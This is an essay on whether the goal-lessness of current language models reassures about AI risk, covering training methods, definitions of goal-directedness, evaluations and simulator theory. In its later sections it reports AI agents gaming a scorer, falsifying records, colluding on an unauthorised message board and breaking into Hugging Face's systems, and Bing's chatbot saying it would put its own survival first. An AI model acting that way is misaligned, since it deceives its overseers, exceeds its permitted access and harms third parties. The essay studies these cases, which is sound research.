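# Do arguments that AI systems lack agency and goals depend on the design of current language models?

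## How facts about today's language models are used to lower estimates of AI risk

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a number of scholars and commentators have argued that the nature of these systems should make people less afraid of advanced AI. They argue that language models imitate human writing, look only one step ahead, keep no aims from one conversation to the next, and reason in words that people can read. Older work on AI risk instead described a machine that pursues a goal relentlessly and treats people as obstacles.

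Even if all these descriptions are accurate, they may not settle much about AI risk. Most people who worry about AI catastrophe worry about systems that do not exist yet, which developers may build differently. How reassuring today's models are therefore depends on what gives them these properties and whether later systems will share that cause.

### How developers make a current model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes all leading models as products of deep learning. A network passes data through many layers of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. Most leading models use the transformer design, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most at each point.

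In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather and clean an enormous body of text, often with images and audio, and train the network to predict the next piece of it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is better at continuing a document than at answering a request.

Developers turn the base model into an assistant by first training it on selected examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward score. In RL from human feedback, the score reflects what people prefer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that this sequence was the "stable and proven recipe" until the start of 2025.

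During 2025 the laboratories added another major training stage, RL on verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and code, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result, without anyone having to approve the steps in between. Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), reports that models trained this way learn to split a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between methods. The text in which a model works through a problem is called its chain of thought. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2025) still calls pretraining the required foundation for everything else.

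Finally, developers add software, known as scaffolding, that gives the finished model tools such as a web browser, control of a computer and stored notes that serve as memory. Scaffolding makes the model agentic, which here means able to carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. A system can be agentic in this sense without having goals of its own.

### The classic argument and its need for goals

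Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, wrote out the older argument for existential risk in order to look for holes in it. Grace, who works at the research project AI Impacts, gives it three steps:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
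3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it from humans.

Each step has its own supporting reasons. Goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, and machine learning may produce it without anyone intending it. According to "coherence arguments", a system that is somewhat goal-directed will come under pressure to pursue its goals more consistently over time.

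The reasons Grace lists for expecting bad goals are that it is hard to aim a machine at what humans want and that most goals tend to create an interest in controlling resources. Harmful goals can also be useful for a while. An AI that aimed only to maximise company revenue might enrich its owner before it had enough influence to do blatant harm. And training may instil a goal other than the one it rewards. Humans could then lose control quickly, through a cycle of AI self-improvement or very powerful technology, or slowly, as AI systems accumulate wealth and power.

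The argument depends on goal-directed systems from its first step. A goal-directed system chooses actions because of the outcome it expects from them, and changes them when other actions would achieve that outcome better, though this definition is contested. Only such a system has a reason to gather resources or resist interference as a means to something else. Grace also doubts that every degree of goal-directedness is dangerous. One could imagine a robot built from a vast number of "if X, then Y" reflexes that tidies a house reliably, yet never searches for a strange new way to tidy and never tries to become more single-minded. The time horizon matters too. A chess player in a timed game who mainly wants to win that game has no reason to leave and raise money for better chess training.

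Grace guessed in 2022 that contemporary training produced something closer to the reflex robot, and then added: "But present systems aren't the concern."

### The reassuring argument

Anyone who wants to draw comfort from present systems has to get from them to the systems that *are* the concern. Laid out in full, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Current AI systems lack some property P, for instance lasting goals.
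2. An AI catastrophe requires systems that have P.
3. Later and more capable systems will lack P too.
4. The risk of catastrophe is therefore lower than the classic argument suggests.

The statement about later systems is the *carry-over premise*. It often goes unstated, but *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?* (2023), an article in TechTalks, states it outright. The article calls it ludicrous to rank a next-word predictor with nuclear war as a risk, and adds that "future developments are unlikely to be any more capable".

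A little arithmetic shows how much rests on this premise. Let *q* be the probability that later, more powerful systems lack P. If catastrophe requires P, then

risk = (1 − *q*) × (risk from powerful systems that have P).

Facts about current models can lower the first factor only by raising *q*. Raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.8 after studying chatbots cuts a person's risk estimate to a quarter of what it was. Someone who expects the next kind of AI to have little in common with chatbots can accept every fact about them and still leave both *q* and the risk estimate unchanged.

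In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis observes that sixty years after the first account of an "intelligence explosion", nobody has seen sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or intractable lethal misalignment. He concludes that this absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism of near-term existential catastrophe". The update is sound against anybody who predicted such things by 2025, but it has much less force against the view that the danger begins with more capable systems, since anyone who holds that view would also expect an uneventful record until such systems exist.

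The most developed recent version of this argument is in Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which compares language models with living things. Organisms must constantly maintain themselves or die, and natural selection has given them drives that serve survival and reproduction, including in many species a drive to dominate rivals. A language model does not maintain itself. It takes its goals from the user's prompt, its weights do not change after training, and it is inactive between inputs. Heylighen infers that language models have no autonomous goals, and that one can dismiss scenarios in which a selfish AI wants to overpower humanity.

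Much of the evidence here concerns language models while the conclusion concerns AI in general, so the argument depends on the premise that facts about language models carry over to other AI systems. Heylighen supports this premise with two arguments. The first is that people select technologies for their usefulness, which favours submissive systems over domineering ones. The second is that a machine designed to maximise one quantity would have too many options to be able to act. Even a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>2000</sup>, possible sequences, far too many for any computer to evaluate.

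That calculation would apply to every design of AI, so it is more likely than an observation about chatbots to hold as designs change. But it proves less than Heylighen needs, because an AI that pursued a goal by rough and fallible methods, as people do, would never have to list all the sequences. Grace had already granted that no physical system, humans included, can maximise exactly, and remarked that humans seem close enough to doing so to be alarming.

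The claim that current systems lack goals of their own is also now disputed. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, examined a breach of the company Hugging Face's systems by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The panel found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

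### Catastrophe without goal-directed AI

It is also possible to doubt that catastrophe requires AI with goals at all. A person can supply the goal.

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in a 2023 post on his blog Noahpinion, *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, that "All they do is talk", and only when somebody tells them to. He could see no plausible mechanism by which language models would end humanity. Three years later, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he wrote that he had been right about chatbots, which are a user interface, but wrong about language models, the underlying technology, which can also write and run software. He still thinks a robot uprising is some way off. His greatest fear is that a terrorist will strip the safeguards from a near-frontier model and have it design viruses and break into automated laboratories to make them. Smith says he does not know whether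 this is possible.

The AI in this scenario doesn't need lasting goals, because it contributes skill while the terrorist supplies the motive and judges when to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise treats malicious use and loss of control as separate risks. It records that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

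A defender of the reassuring argument can reasonably limit it to the risk that AI systems escape human control. They can add that misuse needs a willing human, and that governments have laws, police and access controls for dealing with humans. But the narrower argument justifies lowering only part of the total estimate. Anyone who gives one figure for all AI catastrophe needs a reason other than the models' lack of goals to think misuse is unlikely, even as models become more skilled.

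### Where a property comes from

In arguments about loss of control, the premise that future AI systems will share a property of today's language models may hold for some properties and not others. Whether it holds depends on what causes the property, because the cause determines which changes would remove it.

| Source of the property | Example | A change that could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Network architecture | A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text, so long reasoning passes through written words | A network that runs its layers repeatedly before writing anything |
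| Training objective | Pretraining scores the prediction of the next piece of text | More RL on the results of long tasks |
| Training data | The model resembles human writers because it learned from them | Training on material that AI systems produce by trial and error |
| Deployment | The model runs only when it receives a prompt | Software that keeps it running and gives it a memory |
| Limited ability | The model loses track of long plans | A more capable model of the same design |
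| Developers' choice | A company has its agents wait for human approval | A new decision by that company, or a rival's product |

Some of these changes are much harder than others. A programmer can change how a model is deployed with existing software and without retraining it, while a new architecture generally requires training a new model. Limited ability is an especially poor reason to expect low risk in the long term, since developers are working to make models more capable.

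Heylighen's case draws on several of these sources. He notes that language models are inactive between inputs, which is a fact about deployment. Their tendency to continue a text in morally ordinary ways comes from the training objective and the data. The lack of a metabolism to protect is common to all ordinary software, and Heylighen thinks that intrinsically driven systems would require a computational paradigm fundamentally different from present networks. This lack of a metabolism is the property most likely to remain true of future systems, but its relevance is also the easiest to dispute, because Grace's reasons for expecting goal-directed AI, such as commercial value and the effects of training, do not include self-maintenance.

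Authors sometimes use different words for these sources. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss programs that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals in ordinary language. They attribute the predictability of such agents to their "architecture", meaning the software around the model. The table lists this software under deployment, and a developer could replace it while keeping the same network.

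Training can also change a property without changing the network design. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), attribute the human-like conduct of language models to imitation of human text. They warn that reasoning models go through a second phase of training that optimises for correct answers. They compare this phase to the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people found alien, and suggest that human-like goals may drift during it.

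### What counts as a new paradigm

People often ask whether such properties would persist if the "paradigm", meaning a shared way of building AI, changed. The word can refer to any of several levels, each narrower than the last: neural networks (as opposed to rules that programmers write by hand), deep learning (with its many layers and large datasets), the transformer, pretraining on text, and the RL that developers add on top of pretraining.

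Writers use "paradigm" at these different levels without saying which they mean. Karpathy counts RLVR among the "paradigm changes" of 2025, although the models trained with it were still neural networks pretrained on text. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, from the think tank Brookings, describes researchers who doubt that current machine learning paradigms can reach general intelligence. Some of them blame the focus on language. Others, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, want a return to symbolic reasoning systems, which would be a far larger change than the one Karpathy describes.

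A reassurance can stop holding when the most specific facts about current models change, even if the broader ones stay the same. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took some comfort from how developers then trained their best models, which he summed up in *Success without dignity* as "lots of generative pretraining, tiny amounts of reinforcement learning". He thought the straightest path from there to transformative AI looked relatively favourable. By the end of 2025, according to the Karpathy passage that Willison quotes, laboratories were spending computing power originally intended for pretraining on RLVR, and models of similar size were going through much longer RL runs.

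## What "goal-directed" means and whether current systems are goal-directed

The classic argument for AI risk depends on systems choosing actions because of the outcomes they expect. Nobody can observe an expectation directly, so an observer has to judge from a system's inputs and behavior whether describing it as having goals explains how it responds. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to make that judgment, and they disagree even about whether a thermostat has goals.

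### Four accounts of goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals to the extent that the intentional stance reliably predicts its behavior, whatever the system is made of. Taking the intentional stance means asking what the system believes and wants, then expecting it to act accordingly. This works better for predicting a fox than the physical stance, which astronomers take when they predict a planet's path from its mass and motion. Dennett's account leaves open how much better the predictions must be before goals are more than a figure of speech.

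Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a function that it optimises. An observer who has watched some behaviour can then use Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is that the system is an agent:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) + P(behaviour | device) × P(device)]

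Suppose an observer starts at even odds, and an object in a maze takes a path that is eight times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. The observer's probability that the object is an agent then rises from 50% to about 89%. Orseau and colleagues tried the method on an object moving in a toy grid. The resulting probability is subjective, so two observers with different starting assumptions can watch the same object and reach different answers.

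*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. For example, a rat might press the left of two levers to get food until an experimenter swaps the levers' functions. If the rat learns to press the right lever, the food explains its behaviour, but if it keeps pressing the left one indefinitely, habit explains it better. Applying this definition requires experiments as well as observation, and Kenton and colleagues derive from it a procedure for finding agents in data. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the same idea under the name "functional agency", which makes no claim about consciousness. It also notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans.

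The fourth account makes goal-directedness a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It captures how much better an observer can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among *n* options, the calculation goes like this:

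1. Pick a candidate goal and give each option a number, its utility, for how well it serves that goal.
2. Work out how systems that pursue the goal more or less strictly would choose. Each option gets a probability proportional to exp(*β* × utility). When *β* is zero the choice is random, and as *β* grows the best option becomes almost certain.
3. Find the value of *β* that best predicts what the system really does.
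4. For each choice the system makes, take the logarithm of the predicted probability divided by 1/*n*, the probability under random guessing. The average of these is the score.

A robot is at a junction of four corridors, one of which leads to its charger. If it always goes to the charger, the goal "reach the charger" predicts its choice perfectly and the score, with logarithms to base 2, is log(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits. If it goes to the charger half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other three corridors, the score drops to about 0.2 bits. If it picks evenly among all four, the score is zero. Multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change the score, because a smaller *β* cancels it out. The score is also zero for any goal that the robot's choice cannot affect, such as sunny weather.

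### The objection that any behaviour maximises something

Many older arguments about AI used a simpler definition, in which a goal-directed system is one that maximises a utility function. Coherence arguments appeared to show that capable systems would come to do this. An agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up with what it started with and less money. A more capable agent would presumably correct such flaws until it behaved as if it were maximising a utility function.

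Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that this rules out no behaviour. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, whatever a system has done, some utility function ranks that exact history above every other. A robot arm that twitches at random perfectly maximises a function that awards one point for precisely those twitches and none for anything else. Even paying to end up back where you started need not be a mistake. In a version of the argument that AI Impacts published, an airline could boast of having exploited a passenger who paid to fly out and back, but the passenger wanted the trip.

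*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises, that every behaviour maximises some utility function and that not every behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising a utility function therefore does not make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but finds a closer connection between coherence and goals than Shah allowed. Grace (2021) explains that this matters for AI risk because plenty of behaviour is harmless, so a concept of goal-directedness that fits all behaviour cannot imply danger. Grace takes Shah's "goal-directed" to mean something closer to common sense, such as behaving similarly across different situations and accumulating resources.

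A useful definition therefore has to exclude something, and each of the technical accounts above does. MEG lets the observer restrict candidate goals to states of the world and leave out the system's own actions. The twitching arm then scores close to zero, since its twitches bring about no particular state of the world. MacDermott and colleagues note that any measure needs some way to rule out a utility function that merely copies the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with a plain list of inputs and outputs, and a "goal" that consists of a list of twitches has no advantage over that list. Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes the arm because its twitching wouldn't change if an experimenter reversed its motors.

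One reply to Shah is that no engineer would build a machine that assigned high utility to one particular sequence of twitches. That is surely right, but it needs evidence about engineers and training methods, which coherence alone doesn't provide.

### Autonomy, competence and goals of one's own

Much of the argument over whether AI systems "have goals" comes from mixing goal-directedness up with other properties.

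Goal-directedness is different from autonomy and competence. Autonomy means running without supervision, which a garden sprinkler on a timer can do without pursuing any goal. Competence means being able to do a task well, as a pocket calculator does long division. A beginner at chess is trying hard to win but will probably lose. Earlier AI research often measured goal-directedness by task performance, and by that measure the beginner would seem to have no goal.

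The phrase "goals of its own" has no agreed definition. A taxi driver who detours around a closed road is goal-directed, although the passenger chose the destination. If the driver goes somewhere other than the address the passenger gave, the destination is the driver's own. Similarly, an AI system has a goal of its own if the goal guides its behaviour without an instruction to pursue it, or against the instructions it has. Under this definition, it doesn't matter how the goal arose. People get many of their goals from their upbringing, and we still consider those goals their own.

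Here is how the accounts apply to four systems:

| System | Does a goal predict it better than a simple rule? | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? | Where does the goal come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No. "Heat when below 19°C" predicts everything it does | No | The designer and whoever sets the dial |
| Chess program | Yes. "It will try to win" beats any short list of rules | Yes, if it works out the consequences of moves; no, if it plays from a stored table | The programmers |
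| Chatbot answering one question | Slightly | Sometimes, if the prompt describes the effects | The user's question and the model's training |
| Coding agent working for a day | Yes | Yes, when it can see the effects | The user's request, and possibly training |

Whether a thermostat counts as goal-directed depends on the details of the definition. MEG compares a goal with random guessing, and "keep the room at 19°C" predicts the thermostat's behavior far better than a coin toss would, so the thermostat gets a small positive score of at most one bit per decision. Orseau and colleagues compare a goal with a rule, and here the rule is just as accurate and simpler. Kenton and colleagues' definition depends on whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. If somebody wired the heater backwards so that "on" cooled the room, the thermostat would go on calling for heat as the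 room got colder. But its designer would have built a different thermostat for a house with such a heater, so the system does adapt if the designer counts as part of it.

The same ambiguity affects language models. A model together with its training process adapts to almost anything, because training would have produced different behaviour if developers had rewarded different results. The finished model may or may not adapt in this way. The finished model matters more for questions about risk, because it is what people release and run.

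A chatbot's answer to a single question is little evidence of whether it is goal-directed. The chatbot may be choosing words for their effect on the user, or continuing the text as a helpful character would, and one good answer fits both explanations. Watching a coding agent work for a day provides far more evidence. The agent runs its program, reads the error message, drops one approach and tries another. If its instructions warn that a certain command deletes files, it saves its work some other way.

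### Tests of how hard language models try

In 2025 Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), set out to measure goal-directedness separately from competence. They define it as a model's propensity to use the resources and abilities it has towards a goal it has been given. The score is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

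A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, which even a weak model can do, and 0 means it did no better than random choices. Suppose random choices would produce a 15 cm tower, full use of the model's abilities would produce an 18 cm tower, and the model builds a 17 cm tower. Its score is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

The tests took place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. Models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. There were four main tasks:

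- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, without knowing their heights in advance.
- Cognitive effort: given all the heights, find the division into two towers that makes them most nearly equal.
- Planning and execution: find that division and then build it, with a 20% chance that any action goes wrong and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia appears.
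- A combined task with all of these demands.

Everitt and colleagues tested the component skills separately to find out what each model could do. For example, they asked a model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 times how a model with errors of that size would do on the full task if it used its estimates properly.

Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did less than they were capable of. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. They seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information, but the gap was too small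 to be certain. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model.

Gemini 2.0 Flash also did better when prompted to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its full ability.

These models are now old. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, and had to leave out reasoning models because those kept making up replies from the simulated world. The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short, for example, could skip measurements to be brief. A low score therefore shows that a model pursues the assigned goal weakly, not that it has no goals.

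In a successor study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine behaviour with evidence from inside the model. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, move through grids of between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 squares to a target, and compared its steps with the best possible route. The model made more mistakes in grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating, reflecting or otherwise rearranging a grid without making it harder had no significant effect, so the model was responding to the task rather than to familiar-looking layouts.

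They then added a key, and when a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the target in all 100 attempts. This is a simple case of instrumental behaviour, since the key was useful only for reaching the target. But the model also went for keys that had no use. When the door was removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its few wrong steps were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes to the target and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time. It reached the target in 71% of those attempts, compared with 76% in identical grids without a key.

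A purely goal-directed system would ignore a useless key. The model plausibly goes off course because it learned from stories and games in which keys usually matter. Arghal and colleagues also trained simple programs called probes to read information from the model's internal numbers. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the target, and plans several steps long. The model's moves mostly agreed with this internal information. This suggests that the model had something resembling beliefs and plans, along with habits that worked against the goal.

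### How long a task AI agents can finish

Block towers and small grids are very different from the work companies now give to AI agents. The best-known measurements of longer tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To time the tasks, METR pays skilled people to do most of them.

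The figure measures how difficult a task an AI can finish, though people often take it to mean how long the AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish these tasks much faster than a person would.

In the August 2025 results, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks to measure it precisely. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

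Two statistical checks suggest treating individual time horizons with care. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. This changed the doubling rate by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3.

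*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

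Results from ordinary workplaces are lower still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a projection from METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. The projection for September 2026 is 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

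These disagreements are mostly about competence. The measurements are relevant to goal-directedness because of the kind of task METR counts as long. Such a task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried, than like solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems. An agent that finishes such a task has kept changing its actions to reach one result. It could in principle do this with an enormous stock of learned reactions, like the house-tidying robot that Grace imagined. But as tasks get longer and less like anything in the training data, that explanation requires ever more reactions, while "it is trying to get the program to work" stays just as short.

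### The Hugging Face incident

The most striking evidence comes from a test that went wrong. On July 8th, 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. Each agent had to obtain a secret piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting a specified weakness in a program. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that was unusually persistent. By mistake, some of the exercises were impossible.

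*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They found that agents, usually ones given impossible exercises, started looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

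Within hours the agents had a method for producing the flag for any exercise. They wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way, so they organised joint projects to make their cheating look legitimate. Some tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, and others tried to falsify the records. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents it recruited passed work on to others.

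One of these projects led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 700 agents took part, looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help their peers.

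The goal "get the scorer to record a pass" predicts this behaviour well, including the days of work after the agents already had the flags, whereas "complete the exercise as instructed" predicts it poorly. The agents also repeatedly found new routes when old ones failed, which fits Kenton and colleagues' definition.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others useful information. This fits less easily, because an agent that only wanted its own pass would have refused. They may have volunteered partly because recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and told at least one that it could no longer score anyway. A general habit of cooperation, which language models could easily have learned from human writing, may explain the rest.

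OpenAI decided which period Wijk and colleagues would examine and could remove confidential information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The agents on the message board were a small fraction of those OpenAI launched. The incident shows that current agents can pursue an outcome persistently and inventively for days, but it provides little evidence about how often they would do so when their tasks are possible.

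### Whether the goals are the systems' own

Agents built on the best current models now meet Kenton and colleagues' definition on many long tasks, at least for effects that they can observe. Dennett's intentional stance also fits them, since the best way to predict what a coding agent will do in the next hour is to start from what it is trying to achieve. Orseau and colleagues' comparison would probably favour "agent" over "device" for the same reason, though nobody could list all the inputs and outputs needed to check. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG only in small simulated settings, so there is no score for a leading model. By Everitt and colleagues' measure, the models of early 2025 were partly goal-directed, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident do not look like models that give up early.

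It is much harder to show that these systems have goals of their own. A sceptic can accept every finding above and point out that a person set the task in each case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test and were looking for information about how it was marked. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, even the agents' plans to falsify records were meant to fool the automated scorer, not their human overseers. In another conversation, the same model will translate a recipe without looking for flags. The sceptic can add that in Everitt and colleagues' tests a single discouraging sentence made a model try less hard, which suggests that the prompt supplies much of the motivation as well as the goal. Everitt and colleagues also wonder whether language models are best understood as agents at all.

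This is a strong case against the idea that today's models carry hidden goals from one conversation to the next, but it explains what happened in July less well. The agents had instructions to use a particular weakness. When that was impossible, they pursued a passing score in other ways, though nobody had asked them to pass by any means necessary. The most likely source of that aim is training that rewarded passing scores, which would support the UN panel's finding that current methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. If so, the goal might be inactive in most conversations and become active whenever a model faces a test. Everitt and colleagues' measure would miss it, because they scored models only on the goals given in the prompts.

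The classic argument may not need the stronger claim. A goal-directed system has the same reasons to gather resources and resist interference when someone else chose its goal. The agents in the ExploitGym test built shared tools, obtained access that OpenAI had not given them and broke into another company's systems to pass an assigned exercise. The absence of independent goals is a reason to worry less that an AI will turn on people unprompted, but it is much less reassuring when people constantly give capable agents difficult tasks, as they now do.

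## The claim that language models only imitate people

People often deny that language models have goals of their own on the grounds that they only imitate the people whose writing they learned from. On this view, a chatbot that threatens a user or pleads for its life is repeating a pattern from novels and films and doesn't want anything. People also find the idea of imitation reassuring, reasoning that most human writing comes from fairly decent people, so a model that copies it should behave fairly decently. These two arguments need separate treatment because a system could want nothing and still do harm, or have a decent character that later training spoils.

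### The predictor and its characters

During pretraining, a network learns to assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its predictions don't affect the text that follows or anyone who might read it, so pretraining never rewards the network for steering events, even to make its own task easier.

Software generates text from the network by picking a token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain how this becomes a conversation. A developer places a hidden script before the user's first message. The script describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue, so the most likely continuation is whatever such an assistant would write next. With a different script, the same network will play a different character, such as a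 dishonest car dealer.

A conversation gradually narrows down the range of characters that a chatbot could be playing. The network doesn't settle on one in advance, as an actor in a scripted play does. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, it answers each question in a way that fits its earlier answers, without having chosen an object. When the user gives up, the chatbot names one. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the answers equally well.

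This view, known as simulator theory, holds that the network is a simulator and that any beliefs or goals belong to the characters it produces. It explains some alarming conversations quite well. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. The training text is full of people who want to live and fictional machines that turn on people to protect themselves, so a chatbot that takes on either role will write such things. Shanahan and colleagues write that "it is role-play all the way down", with no true voice underneath.

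### What happens when a character has tools

A system that only plays a character can still be dangerous. Shanahan and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from their own account, because a chatbot that can send email or use a bank account will turn its character's decisions into real events, such as swindling someone out of their money.

To imitate a character accurately, a network also has to reproduce what makes that character effective. If a story's competent burglar finds the back door locked, a good continuation has him try a window. When the network's text controls a robot or a computer, the system as a whole changes its route to reach an outcome, which is the behavior Kenton and colleagues use to define an agent. The effect on the householder is the same whether the aim belongs to the network or to the burglar.

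Simulator theory therefore gives a different reason for hope, which depends on the characters the AI simulates. WillPetillo (2025) writes in *Simulators vs Agents* that an AI may behave safely because it simulates safe things, but that the same ability lets it simulate dangerous or deceptive ones.

The theory counts against the fear that a single schemer is playing every part to serve a hidden plan, because a network trained only to predict text has no evident source for such a plan. But Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, which have had no reinforcement learning, while nearly every model the public uses has had a good deal of it. The researchers say that reinforcement learning's effect on their account is unclear and that the line between simulator and character may start to break down.

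### How imitation brings human habits along with skill

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes (2025) makes the more detailed case for expecting decent behaviour from today's models. He argues that they are mostly nice, but that a future, more brain-like kind of AI will not be. His explanation begins with an unusual feature of pretraining that he calls "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". When the next letter in a training text is "a", training makes the network more likely to write "a" in that context.

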